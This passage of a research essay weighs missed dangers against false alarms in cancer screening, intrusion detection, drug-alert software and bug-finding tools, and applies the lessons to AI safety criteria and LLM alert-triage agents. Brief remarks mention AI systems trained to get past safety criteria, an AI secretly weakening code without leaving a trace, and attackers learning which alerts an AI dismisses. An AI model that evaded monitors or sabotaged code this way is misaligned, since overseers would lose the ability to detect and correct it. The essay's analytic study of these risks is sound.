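| Length of follow-up | Men screened or invited per death prevented | Men treated or additionally diagnosed per death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 9 years | 1,410 | 48 |
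| 16 years | 628 | 18 |
| 23 years | 456 | 12 |

The relative reduction in deaths was larger at nine years (20 percent), but few men in either group had died of prostate cancer by then. Biopsies and surgery cause harm early, while the death they prevent might not have occurred for 20 years. Anyone who judges a strict criterion soon after its introduction is therefore likely to see more of its harms than its benefits. Even after 23 years, though, most of the additional men diagnosed had not avoided a death from prostate cancer.

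### MRI before biopsy

PSA screening needed a way to separate dangerous tumours from harmless ones before a biopsy. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) does this fairly well, because it shows most clinically significant cancers but few of the mildest. Pathologists grade prostate cancers from 1 to 5, and researchers usually count grade 2 and above as significant.

The Göteborg-2 trial in Sweden, which started in 2015, tests whether doctors can safely skip biopsies when an MRI scan looks clear. Researchers randomly assigned about 58,000 men aged 50 to 60 either to a screening invitation or to a control group. They then divided the men who accepted screening into groups that followed different procedures. In the reference group, every man with a PSA level of 3 or more had an MRI scan and, whatever it showed, a systematic biopsy, with additional samples from any suspicious area. In the MRI-targeted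 group, only men with suspicious scans had a biopsy, and doctors sampled only the suspicious areas.

Men in the reference group had biopsies even after clear MRI scans. Wallström and colleagues report that in the first round, those biopsies found ten grade 2 cancers among the 5,994 men assigned to the group. Doctors relying on MRI alone would have missed these cancers or found them later. But men in the MRI-targeted group were 54 percent less likely to be diagnosed with grade 1 cancer.

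*Results after Four Years of Screening for Prostate Cancer* (2024) follows the men over later rounds. Doctors found cancer in 185 of 6,575 men in the MRI-targeted group and 298 of 6,578 in the reference group. The MRI-targeted group's risk of a grade 1 diagnosis was 57 percent lower overall and 75 percent lower in repeat rounds.

The number of significant cancers the new procedure missed is less certain. Men in the MRI-targeted group were 16 percent less likely to be diagnosed with a significant cancer, but the confidence interval runs from 34 percent less likely to 7 percent more likely. Doctors found 15 advanced or high-risk cancers in the MRI-targeted group and 23 in the reference group, and only one of these was in a man with a clear scan. That is reassuring, but four years of follow-up is short for a disease that often takes decades to kill.

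Many of the missed cancers are probably found later. Researchers invite men without a cancer diagnosis back after two to eight years, sooner if their PSA is higher, so a tumour that MRI misses in one round may show up in the next. In September 2024 the researchers stopped taking systematic biopsies from most men in the reference group, so they must now rely mainly on later rounds and follow-up to find the cancers that MRI misses.

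A Stockholm trial, STHLM3-MRI, had similar results. Among men with high PSA levels, 32 percent of the MRI group needed a biopsy, compared with 73 percent of the group assigned to standard biopsies. Doctors found significant cancer in 21 percent of the MRI group and 18 percent of the standard group, and grade 1 cancer in 4 percent of the MRI group and 12 percent of the standard group.

ProScreen, a Finnish trial, adds another blood test between PSA and MRI. Its researchers expected that of 1,000 men screened, about 100 would have high PSA levels, 70 of those would also have a suspicious result on the added blood test, and 35 of those would have a suspicious scan. Biopsies would then find significant cancer in 17. With those 17 as the true positives, precision would rise from 17 percent after PSA to 24 percent after the added blood test and 49 percent after MRI. These figures leave out any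 cancers that the added tests miss.

MRI raises false alarms of its own, especially in younger men. In PROBASE, a German trial that screened men from age 45, 43 percent of scans gave an indeterminate result, and more than half of those turned out to be false alarms. If doctors took biopsies only after more suspicious scans, specificity would rise from 28 to 88 percent. But raising the threshold this way could also delay the diagnosis of some cancers.

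Experts still disagree about whether prostate cancer screening is now good enough to recommend. In November 2026 the American Cancer Society (2026) began recommending PSA tests every two years for men aged 50 to 69 at average risk, citing stronger evidence of benefit and better ways to avoid needless biopsies and treatment. Otis Brawley and Ian Schonman of Johns Hopkins University responded in The Cancer Letter's *ACS strengthens recommendation for prostate cancer screening* (2026), whose headline includes the warning that many people "will hear the endorsement and ignore the limitations". IPCSG's *UK Narrows Prostate Cancer Screening to "A Few Thousand" Men* (2026), a blog post, reports that the UK's screening committee decided in March against population-wide screening and published its decision in May. The committee recommended testing only men aged 45 to 61 who have both a harmful variant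 of the BRCA2 gene and a family history of certain cancers.

The PSA test was thus in use for about three decades while researchers looked for a good second test. If doctors had used surveillance from the start, the wait would have done much less harm. The delay matters less for a safety criterion that researchers use only in the laboratory, but people who rely on a strict criterion are affected by its mistakes until somebody fixes it.

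### Neuroblastoma screening in Japan

Neuroblastoma is a childhood cancer of the nervous system. Most of these tumours release chemicals that doctors can measure in urine, so early detection seemed easy. Screening began in Kyoto in 1973 and spread across Japan in the mid-1980s, with a urine test for babies at six months. According to *Effectiveness of Nationwide Screening Program for Neuroblastoma in Japan*, 1.04 million infants, 87 percent of those in the country, took part in 1997.

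Screening for neuroblastoma can raise the survival rate even if it saves nobody, because many neuroblastomas in infants disappear without treatment and screening finds these too. Katanoda (2016), in *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening*, recounts a 1984 study in which the survival rate of neuroblastoma patients in Kyoto rose from 17.1 to 72.2 percent after screening began. Overdiagnosis alone could account for the whole improvement. Suppose 100 children develop the disease without screening and 17 survive. If screening finds another 200 children with harmless tumours, the survival rate rises to 72 percent (217 of 300), although the same 83 children die.

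Germany and the Canadian province of Quebec also tried screening. *Population Screening for Cancer in High-Income Settings* reports that where screening took place, doctors found three to four times as many small tumours. The number of advanced cancers did not fall, and deaths did not decline faster than in places where screening was uncommon.

Screening babies for neuroblastoma at six months tended to find the less dangerous tumours. Tumours that appear in the first year are often harmless, while about half of all neuroblastomas develop after 18 months and have usually spread by the time doctors find them. A programme can therefore catch a larger share of all neuroblastomas without catching more of the deadly ones. Detecting more harmless tumours exposes more babies to possible surgery or chemotherapy and frightens their parents.

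As early as 1995, Estève, Parker and colleagues warned in *Is neuroblastoma screening evaluation needed and feasible?* that the Japanese programme was causing heavy overdiagnosis. They thought screening at 12 and 18 months might do less harm, but estimated that it would not reduce deaths by much more than 25 percent. To test this, researchers would have had to recruit half a million children a year for five to seven years and follow an equal number of unscreened children.

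Japan's government halted the neuroblastoma screening programme in 2003, and most municipalities stopped screening the following year, according to *Secular Trends in Neuroblastoma Mortality*. Japanese studies had disagreed about whether the screening worked, so the stronger evidence that it saved no lives comes from Germany and Quebec. A second test could not easily have fixed the programme, because it would have had to identify which tumours would disappear, and it still would have missed deadly tumours that had not yet developed.

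### Fewer misses without more false alarms

Breast cancer screening shows that researchers don't always have to fix one kind of error before the other. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) compared this with a procedure in which an AI system helped detect cancers and sorted mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists. They randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the procedures in 2021 and 2022.

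Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without it, while specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. The AI therefore raised the ROC curve at that specificity. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, lowering the radiologists' threshold enough to reach 80.5 percent sensitivity without AI would have raised the false alarm rate from 1.5 to about 2.6 percent. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the trial, that the AI also cut the number of readings by 44 percent.

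The benefit to patients is less clear than the rise in sensitivity suggests. Gommers and colleagues counted "interval cancers", which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. Per 1,000 women, the trial had these results:

| | Cancers found at screening | Interval cancers | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 6.4 | 1.55 | 80.5% |
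| Without AI | 5.0 | 1.76 | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, so most of the additional ones would probably otherwise have been found after the follow-up period, or never. Finding a dangerous cancer several years early could save a life, but some of these cases may be overdiagnosis. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

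The trial still counts against any general rule that missed dangers must come first. A new source of evidence can reduce misses while leaving false alarms unchanged, and designers who find one have no reason to accept more false alarms first. However, radiologists in the Swedish programme had the advantage of already having a working test and years of records with known outcomes.

### Where the comparison with safety criteria fails

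Screening misses some tumours because they grow too fast or don't show up on a mammogram, but tumours don't change their appearance in response to better detection software. A test's sensitivity in one group of women is therefore a fair guide to its sensitivity in a similar group the next year. Past sensitivity may not be a fair guide for a safety criterion if attackers can study it, or if training rewards an AI system for getting past it.

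Follow-up also helps doctors find many of the dangers that screening missed. According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, around 30 percent of cancers in screened women are interval cancers, which are found between screenings. Women with these cancers develop symptoms and see a doctor, and researchers can then check whether their last mammogram was clear. If an AI system secretly weakens a piece of code, there may be no comparable sign, and anyone who later finds the weakness may take it for an ordinary mistake.

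Researchers can estimate how common a disease is, too. Autopsies show how many men have undetected prostate cancer, and the Tokyo hospitals could calculate the precision of their HIV test because they ran further tests on every flagged sample. Designers of AI safeguards often lack a good estimate of the base rate of the behaviour they want to catch, so they can't predict what share of a criterion's alarms will be false.

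Finally, the European researchers could leave tens of thousands of men without an invitation to screening and wait 23 years to compare deaths. Each undetected cancer harmed one man and those close to him, and did not stop the trial. Researchers can run similar comparisons on minor failures of AI systems, but not on a failure that could kill many people the first time it happens.

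## What does the tuning of intrusion detection show?

Attackers, unlike tumours, change their methods to avoid detection. Network defenders also deal with a very low base rate of attacks, and their detectors often raise more alarms than the defenders have time to read. Defenders spend most of their effort on reducing false alarms and seldom learn which attacks they have missed.

### Signatures, anomalies and tuning

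An intrusion detection system checks network traffic or computer logs for signs of an attack and raises an alert when it finds any. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), distinguishes two main kinds. Signature detection compares activity with descriptions of known attacks, such as a string of characters that a particular piece of malware sends. It works well on those attacks but often misses new ones. Anomaly detection usually learns what is normal for a user or a network and flags anything unusual. It can catch new attacks, but it also flags a lot of harmless behaviour, and an attacker may be able to train the system to treat an attack as normal.

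Operators tune a detector after installing it. They can raise the score at which it sends an alert, or make a signature more specific. They can suppress alerts they know to be harmless, such as those set off by the company's own security scanner. They can group related alerts, so that an attacker who probes 200 computers causes one alert instead of 200.

Raising a detector's threshold only moves it along its ROC curve, so it raises fewer false alarms but tends to miss more attacks. Narrowing a signature can have the same effect, because a description that excludes harmless traffic may also exclude variants of the attack. *Alert Alchemy* (Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 17 people at nine organisations who write or manage detection rules. All 17 said that a good rule is specific, but several warned that a rule can be too specific to catch the next version of the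 same attack. One interviewee tries to write a single rule to catch perhaps 80 percent of web shells, programs that give attackers control of a web server, because there are too many to describe individually.

### Axelsson's calculation

Axelsson imagines a small organisation whose computers produce a million log records a day. It suffers two attacks a day, and each affects ten records, so 20 records in a million are dangerous. If a detector flags all 20 and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, Bayes' rule gives

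precision = 0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 67%.

About 10 of the detector's 30 alerts are false. Axelsson also treats each block of ten records as one event, which leaves the proportions unchanged. This gives 100,000 events a day, two of them attacks, and about one false alarm. The table shows the results at other false alarm rates.

| False alarm rate | False alarms per day | Precision if the detector catches every attack | Precision if it catches 70% |
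|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 95% | 93% |

Precision depends much more on the false alarm rate than on sensitivity. A detector built for sensitivity first might catch both attacks, but with the 10 percent false alarm rate of the strict criterion in the earlier example, it would also raise 10,000 false alarms a day. Its designers would have to remove 9,999 of them to reach Axelsson's standard. Even going from 100 false alarms a day to one would take about as large a reduction as Astrée's developers made when they cut false alarms from 1,200 to 11. Those developers could work on one program until they had dealt with nearly every alarm, whereas network traffic keeps changing.

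Axelsson's figures are assumptions, including the limit of about one false alert for every real one that staff can tolerate. The calculation may also understate the chance of catching attacks that take several steps. If a detector has a 30 percent chance of catching each of five steps, independently of the others, it has an 83 percent chance of catching at least one. Its designers could then accept a lower sensitivity to each event in return for fewer false alarms.

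In the published tests that Axelsson reviewed, the anomaly detectors had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. The best signature detector came close to the standard, but signature detectors caught far fewer of the attacks that were new to them. Axelsson also pointed out that vendors cannot keep their signatures secret, so skilled attackers will vary their methods to evade them.

### Why anomaly detectors were rarely deployed

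Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why machine learning had succeeded in spam filtering and product recommendations while hardly anyone used it to find attacks on real networks. One of their answers was that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding things unlike any of them. Mistakes also have worse consequences in security. A shopper can ignore a bad book recommendation, but an analyst has to investigate a false alert, and a missed attack can do serious damage.

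Sommer and Paxson also noted that normal traffic varies widely and that researchers had few realistic recordings to test on, so good laboratory results were weak evidence of performance elsewhere. Even when a detector correctly reported something unusual, an analyst still had to work out whether it was an attack. They advised researchers to target narrower kinds of attack and study what their detectors were actually picking up, rather than abandon anomaly detection.

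Twelve years later, little had changed in the organisations studied in *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022). Only two of the 20 security practitioners surveyed used tools based on machine learning. In interviews, practitioners blamed this on false alarms, a lack of past data for training, and the absence of any body that could certify such tools for government networks. Vermeer and colleagues likewise report that the industry still relies mainly on rules. None of their interviewees named replacing rules with machine learning as an important improvement, although one hoped detection would move towards statistical models and AI.

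In much of the recent research, rules still raise the alerts, and a language model then investigates them and selects the ones a person should see. The AI therefore works in the second stage of the misses-first order, removing false alarms raised by a detector that someone else built.

### What the alerts turn out to be

Many large organisations have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that monitors their networks and investigates alerts. Of the 20 practitioners Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, while only five agreed that the tools often missed attacks. The researchers also interviewed 21 practitioners in seven SOCs, mostly in the UK. One interviewee estimated that 99 percent of alerts were false but said that staff still had to look at them.

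The interviews showed that "false" covered two kinds of alert. A false alarm, in the strict sense, has no security-related event behind it. A "benign trigger", as practitioners called it, correctly matches its rule but has an acceptable explanation. For example, a rule may correctly report an outdated version of Java that a company keeps because its old software needs it. Practitioners classed most of their supposedly false alerts as benign triggers.

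In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues counted such alerts in the logs of an American supercomputing centre. Its nine-person security operations centre (SOC) received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day, although from 2020 a router automatically blocked the source of many of them. The researchers sorted 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause.

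| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The 1,114 alerts in the first row came from only three attacks, with 1,101 of them from a single break-in to a database server. Precision therefore depends on what one counts. It is about 0.01 percent if the danger is a successful attack and at least 27 percent if it is any hostile act. Differences like this may help explain why *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for sorting alerts with several AI agents, cites studies with false positive rates of nearly 99 percent alongside industry reports of 40 to 45 percent.

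Rule writers can fix a strict false alarm for everyone by correcting the rule, but clearing a benign trigger requires knowledge of the local network, which goes out of date. One practitioner told Alahmadi and colleagues about a flood of unusual traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool nobody had mentioned to the SOC. At the supercomputing centre, the most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking system and never documented. The second stage of the misses-first order therefore has to start again at each new site and is never quite finished.

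### Who hears about missed attacks

Companies that sell intrusion detection rules want to cover as many threats as possible, and their customers deal with the false alarms. Vermeer and colleagues found that organisations using such rules valued the coverage but complained about the noise. Some switched off the noisiest rules, and others wrote all their own. All 17 interviewees judged a rule partly by how many alerts it raised, and 16 mentioned false alarms, but only three named missed attacks as a main concern.

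Here too, false alarms are easier to notice than misses, and Vermeer and colleagues found barely any process for learning from missed attacks. One interviewee's organisation tests new rules on the networks of several large customers and treats a rule that raises no alerts there as probably well written. A rule that never matches anything because of a typing error could also pass this test.

Some organisations tolerate more false alarms when the threat is severe. One interviewee would accept a rule whose alerts were wrong half the time if it quickly caught something truly malicious. Tolerance also depends on how the system responds when it flags traffic. One organisation automatically blocks flagged traffic, and its main concern is preventing false alarms because they can interrupt a customer's business. Another switched from blocking traffic to sending alerts, partly because of false alarms.

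Misses are common enough to matter. Yang and colleagues compared the supercomputing centre's alerts with its reports on 11 successful attacks, and found that network alerts had missed four. Users noticed two of these, and the SOC learned of the other two through other tools or people. Several involved stolen accounts, which are hard to detect at a centre whose researchers log in from all over the world. When one intruder used a stolen account to mine cryptocurrency, the SOC could write a new rule only because somebody had discovered the miss. That rule later caught an insider doing the same thing.

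### When suppression hides an attack

Switching off a noisy rule also switches off its correct alerts. One of Vermeer and colleagues' interviewees described a vendor's rule that flagged all use of SMB1, an outdated way of sharing files that attackers can exploit. Many companies still used SMB1 for ordinary work, so the rule raised so many alerts that it "broke everything". Disabling it would have stopped those alerts but also removed a warning of attacks such as WannaCry, malware that spread through SMB1 in 2017.

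Sometimes a rule that causes false alarms is too important to remove and has to be refined instead. A practitioner told Alahmadi and colleagues about a shop that apparently sold a kind of folding table called a "drop table". Attackers use the same words as a database command to delete data, so every sale set off an alert. Suppressing all alerts with those words would hide real attacks, so a refined rule would have to check where the words appeared, for instance in a product name or in a command.

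A well-documented case of an exception that later became dangerous comes from antivirus software. Microsoft used to advise companies that ran its Exchange email server to exclude certain folders and programs from antivirus scans, because scanning them could disrupt the server. In 2021, attackers installed web shells on many Exchange servers. In *Update on the Exchange Server Antivirus Exclusions* (2023), Microsoft told customers to remove some of these exclusions because they could hide web shells and other back doors. The exclusions were meant to keep servers stable, not to reduce false alarms, but an exception made for either reason leaves the same gap in detection.

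The supercomputing centre's staff also make exceptions, ignoring certain alerts from services that have a legitimate reason to move large amounts of data. An intruder who took over one of these services could copy data out without anyone investigating the alerts. An exception for one machine, one rule and a limited time leaves a much smaller gap than switching off a rule altogether.

Grouping alerts is less risky because it doesn't label anything safe, but it can discard evidence. The centre's monitoring software combined many scanning alerts into summaries that left out which computers the attacker had probed. Yang and colleagues could at first identify the target in only about half of the 14.4 million alerts. They recovered many of the missing targets from connection logs, which the centre keeps for just two years.

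### AI systems that sort alerts

An AI system that sorts alerts can save analysts a lot of work, but an attack it dismisses may never be examined again. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested such a system on 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack, 225 of them related to the attack and 1,022 harmless. The system received one alert at a time and could search the surrounding logs before deciding whether to dismiss the alert or pass it to an analyst.

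The researchers tried five common ways of organising an alert investigation, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The best dismissed 40 percent of the attack alerts and the worst 70 percent. Many of these mistakes followed searches that found nothing, though an empty result may only mean that the system searched in the wrong place. With one method, the system dismissed 99 percent of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, compared with 30 percent when at least one found something.

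Asking the model to review its own decisions introduced more errors than it fixed. In one method, the review corrected 16 decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong, and in another it corrected 25 and changed 132 to wrong. Forwarding every alert that any of the five methods flagged would have caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts, but would also have produced 143 false alarms.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA, in which one AI agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. AIDA can dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence that it is harmless or the investigation is sufficiently complete. This rule applies Rudner's argument that the evidence required should depend on how bad a mistake would be. AIDA dismissed only seven of the attack alerts (3.1 percent) and passed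 18.4 percent of all alerts to analysts. The alerts it passed on work out to include about 12 false alarms, or 1.2 percent of the harmless alerts.

The test was easier than it appears from these numbers. Two rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and no harmless alert in the sample came from either rule. A simple filter that flagged only the alerts from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, beating AIDA on both counts, though its designer would have had to know which rules to choose. Only two of the alerts concerned an attacker gaining higher privileges on a machine, so the test provides little evidence of how AIDA would handle the later and more dangerous steps of an attack.

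Newer models did better in a different test. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5 recognised 48 of 50 real attacks in one set of alerts and 4 of 5 in another, and correctly dismissed every false alert in both. Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised all 50 attacks in the first set and 4 of 5 in the second, but wrongly flagged 4 of 50 false alerts in the first and 3 of 30 in the second. With samples this small, even a perfect score can't rule out a miss rate of several percent.

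A low error rate can still mean a lot of work when there are enough alerts. If AIDA wrongly passed on 1.2 percent of the supercomputing centre's alerts, the centre's staff would get roughly 280 to 1,600 false alarms a day.

### Working to a fixed number of alerts

A SOC can also start with the number of alerts its staff can examine and try to catch as many attacks as possible within that limit. Vermeer and colleagues describe a SOC that can handle about 300 alerts a day, almost exactly the number it receives. They warn that adding more rules there could reduce security by overburdening the analysts.

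Suppose *N* events occur each day and the staff can examine *K* alerts. The operator sets the threshold so that

*N* × (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*) = *K*,

where *b* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false alarm rate. When attacks are rare, nearly all the alerts are false, so *f* is close to *K*/*N*. The limit on staff time in effect fixes the false alarm rate, and any improvement in the detector goes into catching more attacks. The conformal method that Luo and colleagues used works the other way round, by fixing the miss rate and putting improvements into reducing false alarms.

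Axelsson's scenario has 100,000 events and two attacks a day. Suppose a detector catches 70 percent of attacks at a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. If its scores for attacks and for harmless events follow bell curves of equal width, it will perform as follows.

| Alerts staff can examine per day | Share of attacks caught |
|---|---|
| 10 | 45% |
| 100 | 70% |
| 300 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 90% |

To catch 99 percent of attacks, the same detector would have to raise about 9,900 alerts a day. If staff read 300 of these at random, they would find 3 percent of the attacks. If they read the 300 highest-scoring alerts instead, they would find 81 percent. For a team that can't read every alert, raising the detector's sensitivity doesn't help unless the team also has a good way to decide which alerts to read first.

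An alert that nobody acts on is in practice a missed danger. In 2013, attackers stole customers' card details from the American retailer Target. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that Target's new detection software had flagged the malware and that its team in Bangalore had passed the alarm to headquarters, where nobody acted on it. Target's security staff had also turned off a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically.

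A fixed limit has dangers of its own. A SOC still has to measure how many attacks fall below the cutoff, for example by staging attacks. An attacker can also push a real attack down the list by setting off many high-scoring alerts with harmless decoys. And if the limit stays the same on a day with unusually many attacks, staff will miss more of them.

AI could make the misses-first order practical again by reading far more alerts than people can. If AIDA kept the error rates from its test, it would reduce the 9,900 alerts to about 118, and the staff would catch 96 percent of attacks instead of 81 percent. But those error rates may not carry over, because the harmless events that a network detector flags are the ones that look most like attacks, so they may be harder for an AI system to clear than the harmless alerts in the test. Attackers could also learn which alerts the AI dismisses and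 design attacks that resemble those alerts.

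## Do people stop using criteria that raise too many false alarms?

A security team that can't read every alert usually keeps its detector running and leaves some alerts unread. Other people refuse to adopt an overcautious criterion, or switch it off after a trial. Some work around it, as users of an AI chatbot do when they reword a question it refused to answer. Adoption figures show only how many people refused a criterion or switched it off. A criterion can therefore have many users and still stop few dangers, because those users ignore its flags or work around it.

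The share of all dangers that a criterion stops is roughly

share stopped = *u* × *s* × *r*,

where *u* is the share of potential users who use it, *s* is its sensitivity and *r* is the share of correct flags that they act on. Workarounds reduce *s*, because some dangerous actions no longer reach the criterion. A designer who follows the misses-first order starts by raising *s*, but the extra false alarms may lower *u* and *r*.

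### Experiments with unreliable alarms

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, interrupted 138 students during a demanding task with alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they responded to roughly half the alarms if half were true. The rest followed an all-or-none strategy.

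Matching the share of alarms you respond to with the share that are true is a poor strategy if you can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75 percent of alarms are true, a person who responds to all of them is right 75 percent of the time. Responding to a random 75 percent lowers that to 62.5 percent (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) and means ignoring a quarter of the real dangers.

If users matched their response rate to the share of flags that are correct, they would act on only about 1 percent of the strict criterion's flags in the 10,000-action example and would probably stop none of the ten dangers. With the lenient criterion, they would act on 41 percent of the flags and stop about three dangers. But Bliss and colleagues didn't test alarms that were nearly always false, and people may behave differently if they can check an alarm before responding.

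Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested both possibilities in four experiments with 256 people, who inspected containers in a simulated chemical plant. Between 10 and 90 percent of the alarms were true, depending on the group. In the first experiment, participants could not check the alarms. Average response rates again looked like matching in the groups with many false alarms, but individuals used very different strategies. Of the 35 people for whom at most half the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90 percent of them, 16 responded to some and three responded to nearly all.

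In the second experiment, participants could check an alarm in about eight seconds, and ignoring alarms almost disappeared. Even when 90 percent of alarms were false, people checked most of them and made the right decision about 98 percent of the time. Little changed when a check took 14 seconds. When Manzey and colleagues instead gave participants another task to do as well, some went back to ignoring alarms. Three of the 12 people in the group with the most false alarms ignored more than 90 percent of them.

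When at most half the alarms were true, people who could check them also completed about 19 percent less of a second task than people who couldn't. A criterion with many false alarms can therefore keep its users' attention if they have the time and means to check its flags, but checking takes time from their other work.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared the effects of false alarms and misses. They asked 32 students to steer a drifting ball with a joystick while watching for a gauge to leave its safe range. Some students had no alarm for the gauge, some had a perfect one, and the rest had one that was wrong in 32 of 80 trials. In one group all 32 errors were false alarms, and in another all were misses.

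The students with false alarms took an average of 1.91 seconds to report a problem with the gauge, compared with 0.88 seconds for those whose alarm missed problems and 0.82 seconds for those with no alarm. They also detected problems less accurately than students with no alarm. Even when their alarm was silent, they steered worse than students without one, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge even though their alarm never missed a problem.

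This suggests that false alarms can make people distrust a "safe" verdict as well as a flag, which would remove much of the benefit of fixing misses first. But Dixon and colleagues had only about eight students in each group, and Manzey and colleagues found no such effect. In their experiments, how much people trusted an alarm's silence depended on how often that silence was correct.

The comparison also made misses less harmful than they often are in practice. Dixon and colleagues told the students which kind of error to expect, and the screen showed after every trial whether they had responded correctly. Students whose alarm missed most problems knew they had to watch the gauge themselves. People who use a real safety criterion often don't find out what it misses, so they may trust it when they shouldn't.

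### Drug alerts that doctors override

Software that doctors use to prescribe drugs often warns them about allergies, drug interactions and unsuitable doses. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of earlier studies, found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of safety alerts. A hospital could therefore report that all its doctors use the software even though they dismiss nearly every warning.

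But many overrides are correct. A patient may have taken two drugs together for years without trouble, or may need a risky drug because nothing else works. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) counted 157,483 alerts, of which doctors overrode about 53 percent. Reviewers examined a sample of the overrides and judged about 53 percent of them appropriate. If the sample was typical, doctors wrongly overrode about a quarter of all alerts.

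These figures don't show how many of the wrong overrides were due to false alarms. Doctors may also override a correct alert because they are in a hurry, find it unclear or disagree with it. To measure the effect of false alarms, researchers would have to reduce them for some doctors and see whether those doctors paid more attention to the remaining alerts.

### Returning for another mammogram

Women who get a false alarm from a mammogram can avoid another by not going back. *False-Positive Results and Return to Screening Mammography* (Miglioretti, 2024) summarises an American study of more than 3.5 million mammograms from over a million women. The table gives the study's results, and its figure for additional imaging comes from the National Cancer Institute.

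| Result of the mammogram | Women who returned for screening |
|---|---|
| Clear | 77% |
| False alarm, additional imaging only | 75% |
| False alarm, biopsy recommended | 67% |
| False alarm, repeat mammogram after six months | 61% |
| False alarm and six-month repeat at two screenings in a row | 56% |

A false alarm that doctors resolved with a few more images had little effect on whether women returned for screening. Women who had to wait six months for another mammogram were 16 percentage points less likely to return than women with clear results.

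Some of the women who seemed to drop out may have had mammograms elsewhere. Voogd, Molnar and colleagues (2024), in *Predictors of re-attendance at biennial screening mammography following a false positive referral*, followed 13,597 Dutch women after false alarms. Of those eligible, 81 percent returned to the screening programme within three years, or 91 percent if women who had follow-up in hospital are included. Women who had a needle biopsy returned to the programme less often than women who had only imaging (76 versus 84 percent), but this difference disappears when hospital follow-up is included.

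The American study may have a similar problem because women could have gone to clinics outside the study, as 2 Minute Medicine notes. But a longer delay between screenings probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Miglioretti says in *Women less likely to return to mammo after false-positive results* that women who needed a six-month repeat were still the least likely to return after five years.

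Whether people return after a false alarm also depends on their history with the programme. In the Dutch study, 84 percent of women who had attended every previous screening returned after a false alarm, compared with 50 percent of those who had missed two or more. Women were also less likely to return if the false alarm came at their first screening. A new criterion might therefore lose more users through its false alarms than an established one with the same error rates.

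Women who stop attending screening after a false alarm may also need it more than most. *Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result* reports that 11.3 percent of Swedish women who had a false alarm developed breast cancer within 20 years, compared with 7.3 percent of other women.

Sometimes the organisers, rather than the users, abandon a programme. According to *Breast Cancer in Asia*, China discontinued an organised breast screening programme because of high false alarm rates and a lack of money.

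### Bug finders that put false alarms first

Astrée's developers began with a program that flagged every possible run-time error and then removed its false alarms. In 2002, the software company Coverity began selling a tool that looks for bugs in code without running it. Unlike Astrée's developers, Coverity usually chose raising fewer false alarms over finding more bugs. Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010) explain in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* that the tool could skip code that caused many false reports. By December 2009, Coverity had about 700 customers.

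Bessey and colleagues found that a tool easily ran into problems if more than 30 percent of its reports were false, and they aimed for less than 20 percent. Because these limits are shares of all reports, they correspond to precisions of 70 and 80 percent. In the 10,000-action example, even the improved version of the strict criterion has a precision of only 50 percent.

The first few reports matter most. If about three in a row are false, people tend to dismiss the tool. The chance that the first three reports are all false is under 1 percent when 20 percent of reports are false, 12.5 percent when half are, and 97 percent at the strict criterion's rate of false reports.

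Programmers who distrust a tool are also quick to label a confusing report false, even when the bug is real, and they then trust the tool even less. Coverity therefore dropped some analyses whose results users found hard to understand. For many years it didn't report concurrency errors, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, because they were hard to explain, even though they weren't very hard to find.

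Coverity's customers seldom noticed missed bugs, though some tested the tool by planting bugs or checking whether it found old ones. Its developers could overlook them too. An early research version ignored most uses of arrays for more than nine months because of a mistake.

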